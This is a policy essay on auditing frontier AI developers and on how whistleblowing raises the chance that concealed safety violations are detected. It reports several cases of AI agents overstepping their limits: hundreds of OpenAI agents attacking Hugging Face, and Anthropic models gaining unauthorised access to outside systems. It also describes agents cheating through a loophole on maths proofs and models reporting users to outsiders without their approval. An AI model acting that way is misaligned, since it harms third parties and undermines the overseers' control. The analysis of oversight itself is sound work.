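After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI invited the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research to examine what its agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) set out the terms in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the data.

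The reviewers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI asked to add. OpenAI also chose the period to be reviewed, 26 June to 13 July. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, and what the agents did and why. The reviewers were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes. Related events outside the period, some as early as May and others after 13 July, were also out of scope.

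Because of these limits, the reviewers could answer every question they had well and still not learn of a violation. A regulator trying to establish when OpenAI discovered the incident would want to know which employees noticed what, and when, but none of the seven questions covered that. Mowshowitz's complaint that OpenAI kept the German wiki out of the review concerns the same problem.

The reviewers' access improved during the review, within the agreed scope. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The reviewers pointed out gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice. They eventually received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also talked in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

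They then checked whether the collection was complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that had sent each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. To pass this check, a company that removed some transcripts would also have to find and remove the matching messages. But the check requires two sets of records that should agree, and both came from OpenAI.

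A month earlier, METR had published a list of the access needed to fully investigate such an incident, and the reviewers got some of that access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the list.

| Access METR wanted for a full investigation | Access the reviewers had at OpenAI |
| --- | --- |
| Run every model involved | They could run one of the models, but not the one mainly responsible. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use that one either. |
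| See complete transcripts or environments | They had a bit over 90 percent of the relevant activity. |
| Interview staff | They spoke with nine researchers. |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | How the behaviour arose in training was out of scope. |

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The reviewers' private report to the company had more than a hundred direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the published version, so the reviewers paraphrased some of the others. They also stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers still can't see the missing evidence, but they can learn from such a statement whether to worry about it.

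Wijk and colleagues acknowledged other weaknesses. The transcripts were so long that AI agents had to do much of the reading. Those agents made mistakes that the reviewers noticed only after some time, and the reviewers expected that others remained. They also wrote that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. Reviewers who take no money can therefore still feel some of the pressure that the Gujarat auditors felt, because they need the company to let them in next time.

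The review mainly showed the public the scale of the attack. The reviewers counted roughly 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages, about 700 of which joined the attack. People had previously believed that one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI's own report, published the same day, gave no number, although the company confirmed the reviewers' figure. The report also left out the prompt that researchers had given the agents, as Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Even with six days and a narrow brief, the three outside reviewers disclosed an important fact that the company had omitted.

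### What Anthropic withheld, and what it changed

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models, with some material removed. METR reviewed the part of the August 2026 report about misalignment (the danger that a model pursues aims its developer never intended). METR had the internal version, so it could compare what Anthropic knew with what it had told the public.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tended to agree with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, mostly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They gave much less weight to the company's safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of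 the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Redacting those examples may have been legitimate, but the public version alone would have given readers too favourable a picture, even though Anthropic had written nothing false. Outsiders noticed this only because they had the full text.

The formal terms of this review were weak. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, and the reviewers had access only to the report, not to the data behind it. But Anthropic redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes in response to its comments.

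METR's next assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This time METR could study extensive non-public data. The reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A regulator would want to hear about that kind of judgement, because a company's duties can depend on it.

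The public can't check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the material could help competitors. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions, and describe the missing evidence in general terms. It added that much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. Giving an auditor more access seems to increase the amount of evidence that the company won't let it publish. A regulator could get around this by receiving the full version in confidence.

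The prospect of an outside review can also lead a company to find its own mistakes. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search had missed some transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff found them in August while preparing material for METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The omission appears to have been an honest error, which outside review is well suited to finding. Staff who were deliberately hiding the fourth incident would have left it out of the material for METR.

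### Evaluators with a desk in the building

One response is to give outsiders roughly the same access as employees. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer host a permanent team of outside evaluators to check whether the company kept its safety commitments and to report incidents. Anthropic began in October with six people from METR. They received company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*). Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information.

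Evaluators who stay for months could hear about a test over lunch and ask why it isn't in the records. That would be better than reading a prepared set of documents. They would also have time to learn where the company keeps its information, unlike an evaluator who visits for six days.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't take away, and isn't independent enough. On independence, Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre alongside some of them. The rules for accountants would treat many such ties as a conflict of interest. Embedded evaluators can be told to leave, unlike the supervisors that governments place inside banks, to whom Amodei had compared them.

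Gyges is right about authority, but the claim that METR is no check at all seems too strong. METR has publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and suggested that the company's models might have crossed a threshold. Money is also less of a concern than it was in Gujarat. METR doesn't charge the companies it assesses, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

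The White House has taken up a looser form of the idea. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called employee-like access for evaluators "a great idea". Later that month, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. One of its four commitments is to partner with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump described the accord as "morally binding", meaning that no court will enforce it. Koch objects that under a voluntary scheme a company will share what it likes and hide the rest, and notes that two days after the signing OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including a contact for one of the outside evaluators. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, embedded evaluators need employees to feel free to talk to them.

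### Auditing against what standard?

Other proposals try to make audits more rigorous. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) describes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they would continuously verify the company's claims, using methods meant to work even if the company tried to deceive them. The review at OpenAI was much closer to the bottom of this scale than the top. Such a scale would stop companies from using the same label, "independently audited", for reviews as different as a week with selected documents and a year with free access to the building.

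Ajeya Cotra, one of the three reviewers at OpenAI, thinks much of the talk about auditing AI developers is premature. Financial auditors can check a company's accounts against an accounting standard. But in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), which she wrote in a personal capacity, Cotra argues that AI developers don't make structured claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. She also argues that the field has no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control.

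Her objection applies more to some questions than to others. Nobody can yet audit the statement "this model is safe" the way an accountant audits a balance sheet. But an auditor can check whether a company ran the ten intrusion tests it promised, how many the model passed, and whether the published summary gives the same number. Willful concealment is also easiest to prove on specific questions like these, and a framework with precise promises would give auditors more of them to check.

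Schuett suggests that developers also have an internal audit team, separate from senior management, that reports directly to the board. Such a team could have wider access than any outside auditor or tester, and employees could take their concerns to it. Schuett concedes that senior managers might come to control the team anyway. The team would also report its findings to the board rather than to the regulator.

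### Evaluation by force of law

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose AI model without an invitation from the provider, under Article 92 of the EU AI Act. It can do this to check whether the provider complies with the law, if the documents it has requested don't settle the question, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, and can demand access through the model's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including access to source code.

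The Commission picks the evaluators and the questions, which takes most of the decisions about an audit away from the company. A provider that refuses access, or answers a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, risks a fine under the Act of up to 3 percent of turnover. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. A fine that large might deter a developer from handing over only 299 of 300 records.

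The Commission still has to know what to ask for, since a request for access must state its purpose and reasons. Evaluations under Article 92 also examine the model, so they could establish that it breaks into five networks, but not that a manager saw the same result in March and told the team to leave it out of the summary. It is also unsettled whether this evaluation power covers models that a company uses only internally.

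### The record that nobody handed over

Auditors can check a large amount of material systematically. The reviewers at OpenAI traced messages across 1,300 transcripts, which few employees would have had the time or reason to do, and the technicians in Gujarat found false readings at plant after plant. An employee usually sees much less, but may know about something that never reached the auditor, such as a test that the team ran twice and recorded once, or a model version that managers kept off the list.

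An auditor's knowledge and an insider's are most useful together. In the invented case, an auditor who received 299 test records could write a careful and accurate report on those tests. An engineer who had worked on the missing test could tell the regulator that it existed, roughly when the team ran it, and where to look for the results. The regulator could then demand that record by name.

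## Why an employee's report raises the chance of detection

A developer that leaves a failed test out of its records has something to gain, such as an earlier release, and something to lose if the regulator finds out. Economists usually analyse this choice with a theory from Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people break the law when they expect more from it than from anything else they could do with their time and resources. For a company that cares only about money, this comes down to one condition. A fine deters a violation if

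*p* × *F* > *g*

where *p* is the chance that the company has to pay, *F* is the fine, and *g* is the company's gain from the violation.

Suppose the developer would gain $50 million by releasing its model early, and the regulator relies on an audit that has a 5 percent chance of finding the violation. To deter the release, the fine would have to exceed $1 billion, because 5 percent of $1 billion is $50 million. Few legislatures would set a fine that high for one false summary, so raising *p* is more practical. Becker reported that people with judicial experience commonly thought a change in the probability of conviction affected crime more than a change in the punishment, though none of the prominent theories explained why.

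In Becker's theory, the state raises *p* by spending more on police and courts. Givati (2016), in *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards*, points out that someone other than the violator, such as an employee, almost always already knows about a violation. The state can therefore try to get the information from that person instead of paying investigators to rediscover it.

### What forty witnesses add

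Suppose *n* people know about a violation, and each of them independently reports it with probability *q*. The chance that they all stay silent is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If 40 people know about a violation and each independently has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 55 percent. Each person is very likely to keep quiet, but the company needs all 40 to do so. With five people, the chance falls to about 10 percent. For the dozen who knew about the failed intrusion test in the invented case, it is about 22 percent.

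These numbers are only an illustration, but they show how much the required fine depends on the number of witnesses. Nobody can easily measure *q*, since witnesses who say nothing don't appear in any statistics.

| How the regulator could find out | Detection probability | Fine needed to deter a $50 million gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audit only | 5% | $1 billion |
| Five insiders, no audit | 10% | $520 million |
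| Five insiders and an audit | 14% | $354 million |
| Forty insiders, no audit | 55% | $90 million |
| Forty insiders and an audit | 58% | $87 million |

The table assumes that every violation the regulator hears about ends in a fine. If the regulator could prove only half of them, the fines would have to be twice as large.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar view without the formula. It compares six ways for countries to check each other's compliance with AI rules, including security features in chips and sensors in data centres. Whistleblower programmes are among the simplest and the closest to ready, but their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on "the number and loyalty of accomplices", which correspond roughly to *n* and *q*.

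Better detection does little to deter violations if the penalty is small. Under SB 53's $1 million cap, a violation worth $50 million to a company would be profitable even if detection were certain. With a 58 percent chance of detection, the cap deters only violations worth less than about $580,000. If the fine were €300 million, the EU's maximum for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the expected fine with an audit alone would be €15 million, too little to deter a violation worth €50 million. With both an audit and 40 insiders who could report, the expected fine would be €173 million. For whistleblowing to have the same deterrent effect in California, it would have to lead to other losses, such as damages, cancelled contracts or penalties under the state's older consumer laws.

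### When colleagues stay silent together

The 55 percent figure depends heavily on each person deciding independently. People at one company have the same managers, hear the same rumours about what happened to the last person who complained, and often own shares in the company, so whatever keeps one of them quiet probably affects the others.

Suppose that each insider has a 4 percent chance of reporting in half of companies and no chance in the other half. The average is still 2 percent. With 40 insiders per company, the chance of at least one report is 80 percent in the first group and zero in the second, so the overall chance is 40 percent, down from 55 percent when every insider has a 2 percent chance.

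The effect on deterrence is worse than that average suggests, because managers probably know roughly which group their company is in. With the 5 percent audit added, a fine of about $61 million would deter companies where employees report violations, but deterring companies where employees stay silent would still take a fine of $1 billion. The silent companies may also have the most to hide, since a company that plans to break the law has a reason to frighten its staff first. A regulator that wants more tips should therefore pay particular attention to developers it never hears about from employees.

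### Why concealment has witnesses

Willful concealment is the kind of violation that insiders are best placed to expose. To hide a failed intrusion test, someone has to decide to leave it out, someone has to write a false summary, and the engineers who ran the test have to go along. Managers have to give instructions, and a written instruction, such as a message asking a colleague to move a file, can survive for years. An insider can also tell the regulator that a manager read the result before approving the summary, whereas the raw test data would show only that the summary was false.

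*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases picked at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers were insiders, and at least 90 percent understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. Between 20 and 33 percent had taken part in it.

*Whistle Blowing*, a study of the US False Claims Act, argues that in fraud generally, the main witnesses are often implicated themselves, because fraudsters plan in secret. These accomplices can often give the best evidence but have the most to fear from giving it, so the authorities may need to promise them immunity or a reward.

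The wrongdoing was ongoing in 80 percent of Beri and Baker's cases, and where they knew the end date, it typically lasted about three years. A long-running violation gives people more time to report, but the 2 percent should not be applied again for each year. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first reported within a year of discovering the problem, so someone who has kept quiet for two years may well continue to do so. Time probably helps more through staff turnover, because new people join, learn about the violation and decide for themselves whether to report it, while those who leave still know about it.

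Beri and Baker included only well-known whistleblowers whose reports succeeded, so their figures don't show how many witnesses stayed silent. They acknowledge this limitation and tried to compensate by noting what the whistleblowers' colleagues had done.

### Telling fewer people

A company that understands the formula will try to reduce *n*. If only five people know of a violation instead of 40, the detection probability in the example falls from 58 percent to 14 percent. Secrecy may also reduce *q*, because the source of a tip is easier to find among five suspects than among 40. If *q* fell to 1 percent, the chance of a tip from the five would be about 5 percent.

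Compartmentalisation is a normal security practice, and AI developers have good reasons to restrict access to model weights and dangerous test results. But using it to hide a violation creates problems for the company. The engineers who build safeguards need to know which attacks worked. If they believe the model passed, they will work on the wrong problems, and the next team will plan its own tests around a false result. If only five people know the real result, they have to do all the work that depends on it, and the company becomes dependent on them. Someone outside the group may also notice that a folder everyone used a month earlier is now locked.

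The company could also hire fewer potential witnesses. *Whistle‐blowing and the incentive to hire* (2024) argues that reward schemes can discourage employers from hiring productive workers, because any new employee might report them. This effect seems unlikely to matter much for a developer competing for scarce researchers, though it could affect who the developer allows onto its most sensitive teams.

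Unsanctioned deployment inside a company is easy to compartmentalise because a developer can restrict an internal model to a small team without arousing suspicion. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing the most capable models, lists unsanctioned deployment, including internal deployment, among the main difficulties of enforcement and recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers.

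### What a reward has to cover

The state can try to raise *q* by paying for information instead of waiting for *n* to grow. An employee who cares only about money will report if the reward, multiplied by the chance that the report succeeds, exceeds the personal cost. Suppose that reporting would cost an engineer $2 million in future earnings, and that half of true reports lead to a fine. The reward must then exceed $4 million. US financial regulators pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected, as Givati (2017) explains in *Of Snitches and Riches*. Even at 30 percent, a reward that large would require a penalty of more than about $13 million, and a $1 million penalty could fund a reward of at most $300,000.

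Givati concludes that a minor violation may need a larger reward than a serious one, because the law often punishes it so lightly that only a high chance of detection will deter it. A young employee at a start-up may also need a larger reward than someone near retirement at a car manufacturer, who has less of a career to lose. But in the 2016 model, the best reward rises with the personal harm from reporting only up to a point. If reporting would ruin the whistleblower's life, society may do better to offer no reward and tolerate the violation.

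False reports complicate the calculation. If regulators sometimes fine innocent companies, obeying the law protects a company less. The deterrence condition becomes

(*p* − *p*₀) × *F* > *g*

where *p*₀ is the chance that a company pays the fine although it complied. With the earlier figure of 58 percent for a guilty company, and 20 percent for an innocent one, the fine needed to deter a $50 million gain rises from $87 million to about $133 million.

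Regulators can raise the reward for reporting. In Givati's model, a larger reward brings in more true reports than false ones, up to a point. Beyond that point, a reward large enough to deter the company would also tempt employees to invent violations, and the best reward drops to zero. When the risk of false reports is small, the model favours rewards over hiring more investigators, because a reward transfers money from one person to another, while an investigation uses up working time.

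The reward also has to stay below the penalty. If a regulator paid $12 million for a tip that led to a $10 million fine, a company and an employee could stage a violation, report it and split the difference. Paying a percentage of the fine prevents this, but the company can still outbid the regulator. With a fine of $10 million and a reward of 20 percent, a company would gain by paying a single witness $3 million to keep quiet. If there were many witnesses, each would want at least the $2 million reward, so buying off more than five would cost more than the fine, and a larger reward would lower that number.

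*Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, 2017) adds a second penalty to the model, for employees who knowingly lie. Larger rewards need to come with tougher penalties for lying. But when companies can retaliate in ways that courts can't see, nobody reports if the reward is below a certain minimum, however well rewards and penalties are balanced.

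In their model, courts also have to set the right standard of proof. If it is too strict, employees never report, because they expect to lose. If it is too lax, they report whether or not the company is guilty. In both cases the company has no reason to obey the law. Making courts more accurate is the only change that helps in every respect. This is another reason to prefer precise safety frameworks. A court can decide fairly reliably whether a model that broke into five networks exceeded a limit of two, but it would make many more mistakes in deciding whether a release was reckless.

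Buccirossi and colleagues observe that fraudulent reports have not been a major problem for several US reward programmes, despite what critics predicted.

Rewards can also affect whether employees report internally. In a model by Iwasaki (2025), as the reward for going to the authorities rises, employees first become more likely to report internally, then less likely, and eventually stop. Internal reports may prevent a violation before it does harm, while external reports deter companies from committing one, so the best reward balances these benefits. Buccirossi and colleagues are more suspicious of internal reporting when senior managers are involved, because those managers can use an internal channel to identify the witness and offer a promotion or payment in return for silence. The researchers conclude that reward programmes should not require employees to report internally first.

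### What moves people who don't do it for money

Many whistleblowers do not behave like the employee in these models. At least 87 percent of those in Beri and Baker's sample appeared to have some moral motive, while financial incentives played a part in 27 percent of cases. Whistleblowers have a reason to describe themselves as altruistic, so Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case. They also point out that financial rewards were rarely available, so the 27 percent figure may understate how much money could matter.

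Heyes and Kapur (2009), in *An economic model of whistle-blower policy*, compare three possible motives for reporting: to clear one's conscience, to do what is best for society, and to hurt one's employer. The best policy depends on which motive is most common. If reporting a small lapse would bankrupt the company, an employee who wants to do what is best for society might keep quiet, while one with a grudge would be more eager to report it.

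In Becker's condition, the size of the fine does not affect the probability of detection, so a bigger fine always deters more. But when witnesses are public-spirited, a bigger fine may reduce the number of tips. Heyes and Kapur find that the best policy generally involves neither the largest possible penalty nor the routine pursuit of every tip, even if pursuing tips cost nothing.

Some AI safety researchers joined their company because they think it more responsible than its competitors. They could reasonably hesitate to report a paperwork violation if the likely result was a ban on the company's next model. A regulator known for proportionate penalties might hear more from them.

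### Threats, and how a regulator can blunt them

A company can also lower *q* by threatening its staff. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, show that a regulator can make such threats easy for the company to use by responding too readily to tips.

Suppose the regulator inspects a company only after receiving a tip. The managers can then threaten that, if an inspector ever appears, they will punish the few people who could have sent the tip. If the threat works, nobody reports, no inspector comes, and the managers never have to carry it out.

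Suppose the regulator inspects half of the companies it receives tips about and a tenth of the others. If it receives tips about 10 of 100 companies, it will inspect five of those 10 and nine of the other 90. Managers of an inspected company would then know only that there is a 36 percent chance that someone tipped off the regulator. To keep their threat of retaliation credible, they would have to punish staff after random inspections too, including staff who had kept quiet. That is expensive, and it gives staff less reason to keep quiet.

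This protection requires the regulator to make nine inspections that no tip prompted and to leave five tips uninvestigated. Leaving a tip uninvestigated would be hard to accept if it concerned an imminent danger. Making the extra inspections looks feasible for AI, since there are few frontier developers. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Muço, 2019) identifies two ways random audits might encourage reports: they let a whistleblower plausibly deny having made one, and they raise the chance that someone will listen. In the table above, the audit adds only about three percentage points to the chance of detection with 40 insiders. If it also gave them enough cover to raise *q* from 2 to 3 percent, the chance of detection would reach 72 percent.

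Threats also make silence hard to interpret, because a regulator that receives no complaints can't tell whether the company is honest or its staff are afraid. Chassang and Padró i Miquel cite eBay, where buyers and sellers rated each other and could retaliate for bad ratings, and about 99.1 percent of the ratings were positive.

To get around this, they suggest that the regulator first make random inspections common enough, relative to those that follow reports, that people start to report. It should then raise both inspection rates while keeping their ratio the same, for example from 10 percent after a report and 2 percent without one to 50 percent and 10 percent. In their model, this ratio determines whether an insider who has seen a given violation dares to report it. If reports then fall as inspections increase, the likely reason is less wrongdoing rather than more fear.

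### Waiting for someone else

The detection formula assumes that adding witnesses doesn't change how each of them behaves. That assumption fails in the volunteer's dilemma, which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described in 1985. Everyone in a group wants somebody to act, but acting is a burden, so each person hopes that another will do it.

Let *v* be what each witness thinks it is worth for somebody to report, and *c* the cost to the one who does. A witness is undecided between reporting and waiting when *v*, multiplied by the chance that all the others stay silent, equals *c*. If everyone reasons this way, the chance that nobody reports is

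(*c*/*v*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1))

Suppose a witness loses half as much by reporting as they gain from a report being made. The chance of at least one report is then 75 percent with two witnesses, 58 percent with five, and 51 percent with 40. Adding witnesses makes a report less likely, the opposite of what the simple formula predicts.

The truth for AI companies probably lies between the two. Witnesses can agree to report together, and some people feel obliged to act whatever their colleagues do. Beri and Baker's cases can't show which is closer, because somebody reported in all of them. The dilemma is a good reason to reward only the first person to come forward, since anyone who waits may lose the money. Buccirossi and colleagues describe earlier work by one of them, Giancarlo Spagnolo, on companies that break the law together. Rewarding the first to confess with money from the others' fines makes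 the companies distrust each other. In theory, this can deter them completely, even if the authorities never inspect anyone.

Sometimes the witnesses don't want anyone to report. They may think that the company's own limit was too cautious, or that a competitor would release something worse if they delayed. Then *q*, each witness's chance of reporting, is close to zero, and neither cover nor advice will raise it much. Owning company shares or fearing dismissal can also keep *q* close to zero for AI employees who do disapprove.

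If nobody at the company has noticed an honest error, *n* is zero, and so is the chance of a report, even if staff would be willing to make one.

### Fewer people in the room

The number of human witnesses is likely to fall as AI systems do more of the work. An intrusion test that once needed 40 people to design, run, grade and write up might need five people and several hundred agents. If the agents never report anything, the chance of a tip in the earlier example falls from 55 percent to 10 percent. The company would get the secrecy of compartmentalisation without most of its drawbacks, because the agents would have all the information they needed to do the work.

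The Hugging Face intrusion, which involved roughly 1,200 agents, suggests what this could look like. The agents left a very detailed written record, which could be better evidence than anyone's memory, but the company holds that record.

### AI systems as whistleblowers

Some researchers have considered whether AI systems could make the reports themselves. In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed the press or law enforcement in tests where it had access to a computer, saw serious wrongdoing by its users and had instructions to take initiative. Later that year, Agrawal and colleagues built WhistleBench, which uses staged cases of misconduct to measure how often models pass information to outsiders or compliance staff without the user's approval. They found that models differed widely and reported much more often when instructed to act morally.

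*Агенти ШІ тепер можуть робити доноси один на одного* (Сизов, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 AI agents worked on mathematical problems. One agent found a loophole, and cheating spread through the group. Other agents checked the false proofs, warned the rest of the group and complained to the organisers, using a tool meant for reporting software faults when they had no other channel. In the end, whistleblowers outnumbered cheaters by 24 to 14.

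In the same month, two hotlines opened where AI agents can report suspected misbehaviour by other agents, according to Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outside reviewers of the Hugging Face intrusion, built one for agents with very limited internet access. The other also accepts reports from people and lets them choose whether to make a report public, as Сизов explains.

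An agent that reports another agent may alert people to an incident that nobody had noticed, which would increase *n*. It is less clear that agents would expose managers who are hiding a violation. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the producer of an AI system can monitor and modify the system's behaviour and internal workings. A company can frighten its engineers, but it has more control over a model, which it can retrain until it never reports anything or simply give different instructions. Copies of one model are also likely to make the same choice in the same situation, so a thousand copies may raise the chance of detection little more than one independent witness would.

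False alarms could also be frequent. Developers test their models on many invented scenarios, some containing staged crimes, and an agent that took them seriously would flood a regulator with reports of things that never happened. Slavkovik and colleagues also worry that attackers could exploit a reporting channel to extract confidential information. They list this risk among the reasons for producers to resist the idea, along with the cost and the advantage producers get from knowing more than everyone else.

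Their own proposal allows a report only if it concerns the producer rather than the user, comes from information the agent had privileged access to, contains a serious allegation and fits the reliable evidence. The agent must use an approved channel and normally start with the company's compliance department. It may go directly to an independent auditor or a regulator only in urgent cases, but a report can be escalated if the compliance department fails to deal with it. Human investigators would then see the report under a pseudonym.

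These rules would reduce false alarms, but sending reports to the compliance department first creates the problem Buccirossi and colleagues identified for human employees. Managers who are hiding a violation would be among the first to learn that a model had detected it, and could replace the model before the next test. An agent that reported directly to an outside evaluator would be more useful, although the company would still decide how to train it.

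## What tips have uncovered in other industries

Nobody has measured how often employees of AI companies report violations, so the 2 percent chance in the earlier examples was a guess. Researchers do have decades of records on fraud. Employees expose a substantial share of the frauds that come to light, though a smaller share than advocates often claim. There is also some evidence that paying for tips deters fraud.

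### How frauds come to light

The largest collection of cases comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body that asks its members how the frauds they investigated were first detected. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, the newest edition of ACFE's *Report to the Nations*, covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43 percent of them, internal audit 15 percent, management review 13 percent and external audit 2 percent.

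Employees sent 55 percent of the tips, customers 21 percent and vendors 11 percent. Another 14 percent were anonymous. Tips from known employees therefore exposed about 24 percent of the frauds. If all the anonymous tips came from employees, the figure would be about 30 percent.

The frauds that ACFE counts are committed against the employer, by people who enrich themselves by misusing its resources. A clerk might pay invoices from a supplier that doesn't exist, for example. Only 6 percent of the cases involved false financial statements. A colleague who notices the fake supplier can tell the boss, who will usually want to know. Whistleblowers who bypassed the formal channels most often went to their direct supervisor. This is harder for an engineer who knows that an AI developer lied about a failed test, because the supervisor may have taken part in the lie.

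Frauds committed by the company itself are a closer match to hidden noncompliance in AI companies. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied who exposed the frauds that came to light in large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and kept those against US companies with at least $750 million in assets. They then removed weak or unsuitable cases, such as suits that judges had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million, which left 216 alleged frauds. For each one, they read roughly 800 news articles to identify whose actions first led to its exposure.

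Employees exposed 17 percent of the frauds, stock analysts 14 percent, and journalists and industry regulators 13 percent each. Auditors exposed 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, exposed 7 percent. When Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, the journalists' share rose to 24 percent and the other shares changed little.

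These results depend partly on the study's rule of crediting whoever came first. Under that rule, credit for exposing the Enron fraud went to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than to Sherron Watkins, the employee widely known as the Enron whistleblower. If an employee secretly tipped off a journalist, the journalist got the credit, so the 17 percent credited to employees may be too low. The companies also settled without a verdict, usually admitting nothing, so some of the "frauds" may have been negligence or honest mistakes.

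### Where the 40 percent figure comes from

Advocates of AI whistleblowing sometimes give a more striking number, such as the claim in *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide to drafting such laws, that whistleblower protections "surface 40% of fraud" in other industries, compared with 16.5 percent for internal audits. The guide cites Katyal's article on private accountability, which cites a 2017 newspaper story.

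The numbers match those in ACFE's *Report to the Nations on Occupational Fraud and Abuse* (2016), almost certainly their original source, but their meaning has since changed.

| Where the figure appears | What exposed about 40 percent of frauds |
| --- | --- |
| ACFE, 2016 | Tips from anyone, including customers and vendors (39.1 percent) |
| Katyal | Tips from employees ("nearly 40 percent") |
| Ganz and Koch | Whistleblower protections (40 percent) |

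In ACFE's 2016 data, employees sent 51.5 percent of the tips, so they exposed about 20 percent of the frauds, only slightly more than the 16.5 percent that internal audit found. The data also can't show how much legal protection contributed, because ACFE counted tips whether or not a law protected the people who sent them.

### A share of detected cases is not a detection rate

All of these percentages leave out the frauds that nobody discovered. If companies commit 300 frauds and 100 are discovered, 43 of them through tips, then tips exposed 43 percent of the discovered frauds but only 14 percent of all the frauds. ACFE cautions that its cases do not include every fraud.

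The share of detected frauds that tips expose can even rise when detection gets worse. If tips and audits each expose 40 frauds, tips account for half. If the government then abolishes audits, tips will account for all the detected frauds, but the total will fall from 80 to 40.

It is hard to judge whether hotlines help detect fraud. In 2016 data from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), tips exposed 47 percent of frauds at organisations with a hotline and 28 percent at those without one. The hotlines may have brought in more tips, but larger organisations were also much more likely to have hotlines, and they differ from smaller ones in many other ways. ACFE's 2026 report has somewhat better evidence because it measures how long frauds lasted before someone found them. The median was 11 months at organisations with a formal reporting channel and 17 months at those without.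 This comparison isn't an experiment either, so other differences between the organisations could explain the gap.

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how many frauds stay hidden. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large US public companies, including Enron. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's clients had to find new auditors. The new auditors had good reason to look hard for anything Andersen had missed, and journalists and investors were suspicious too.

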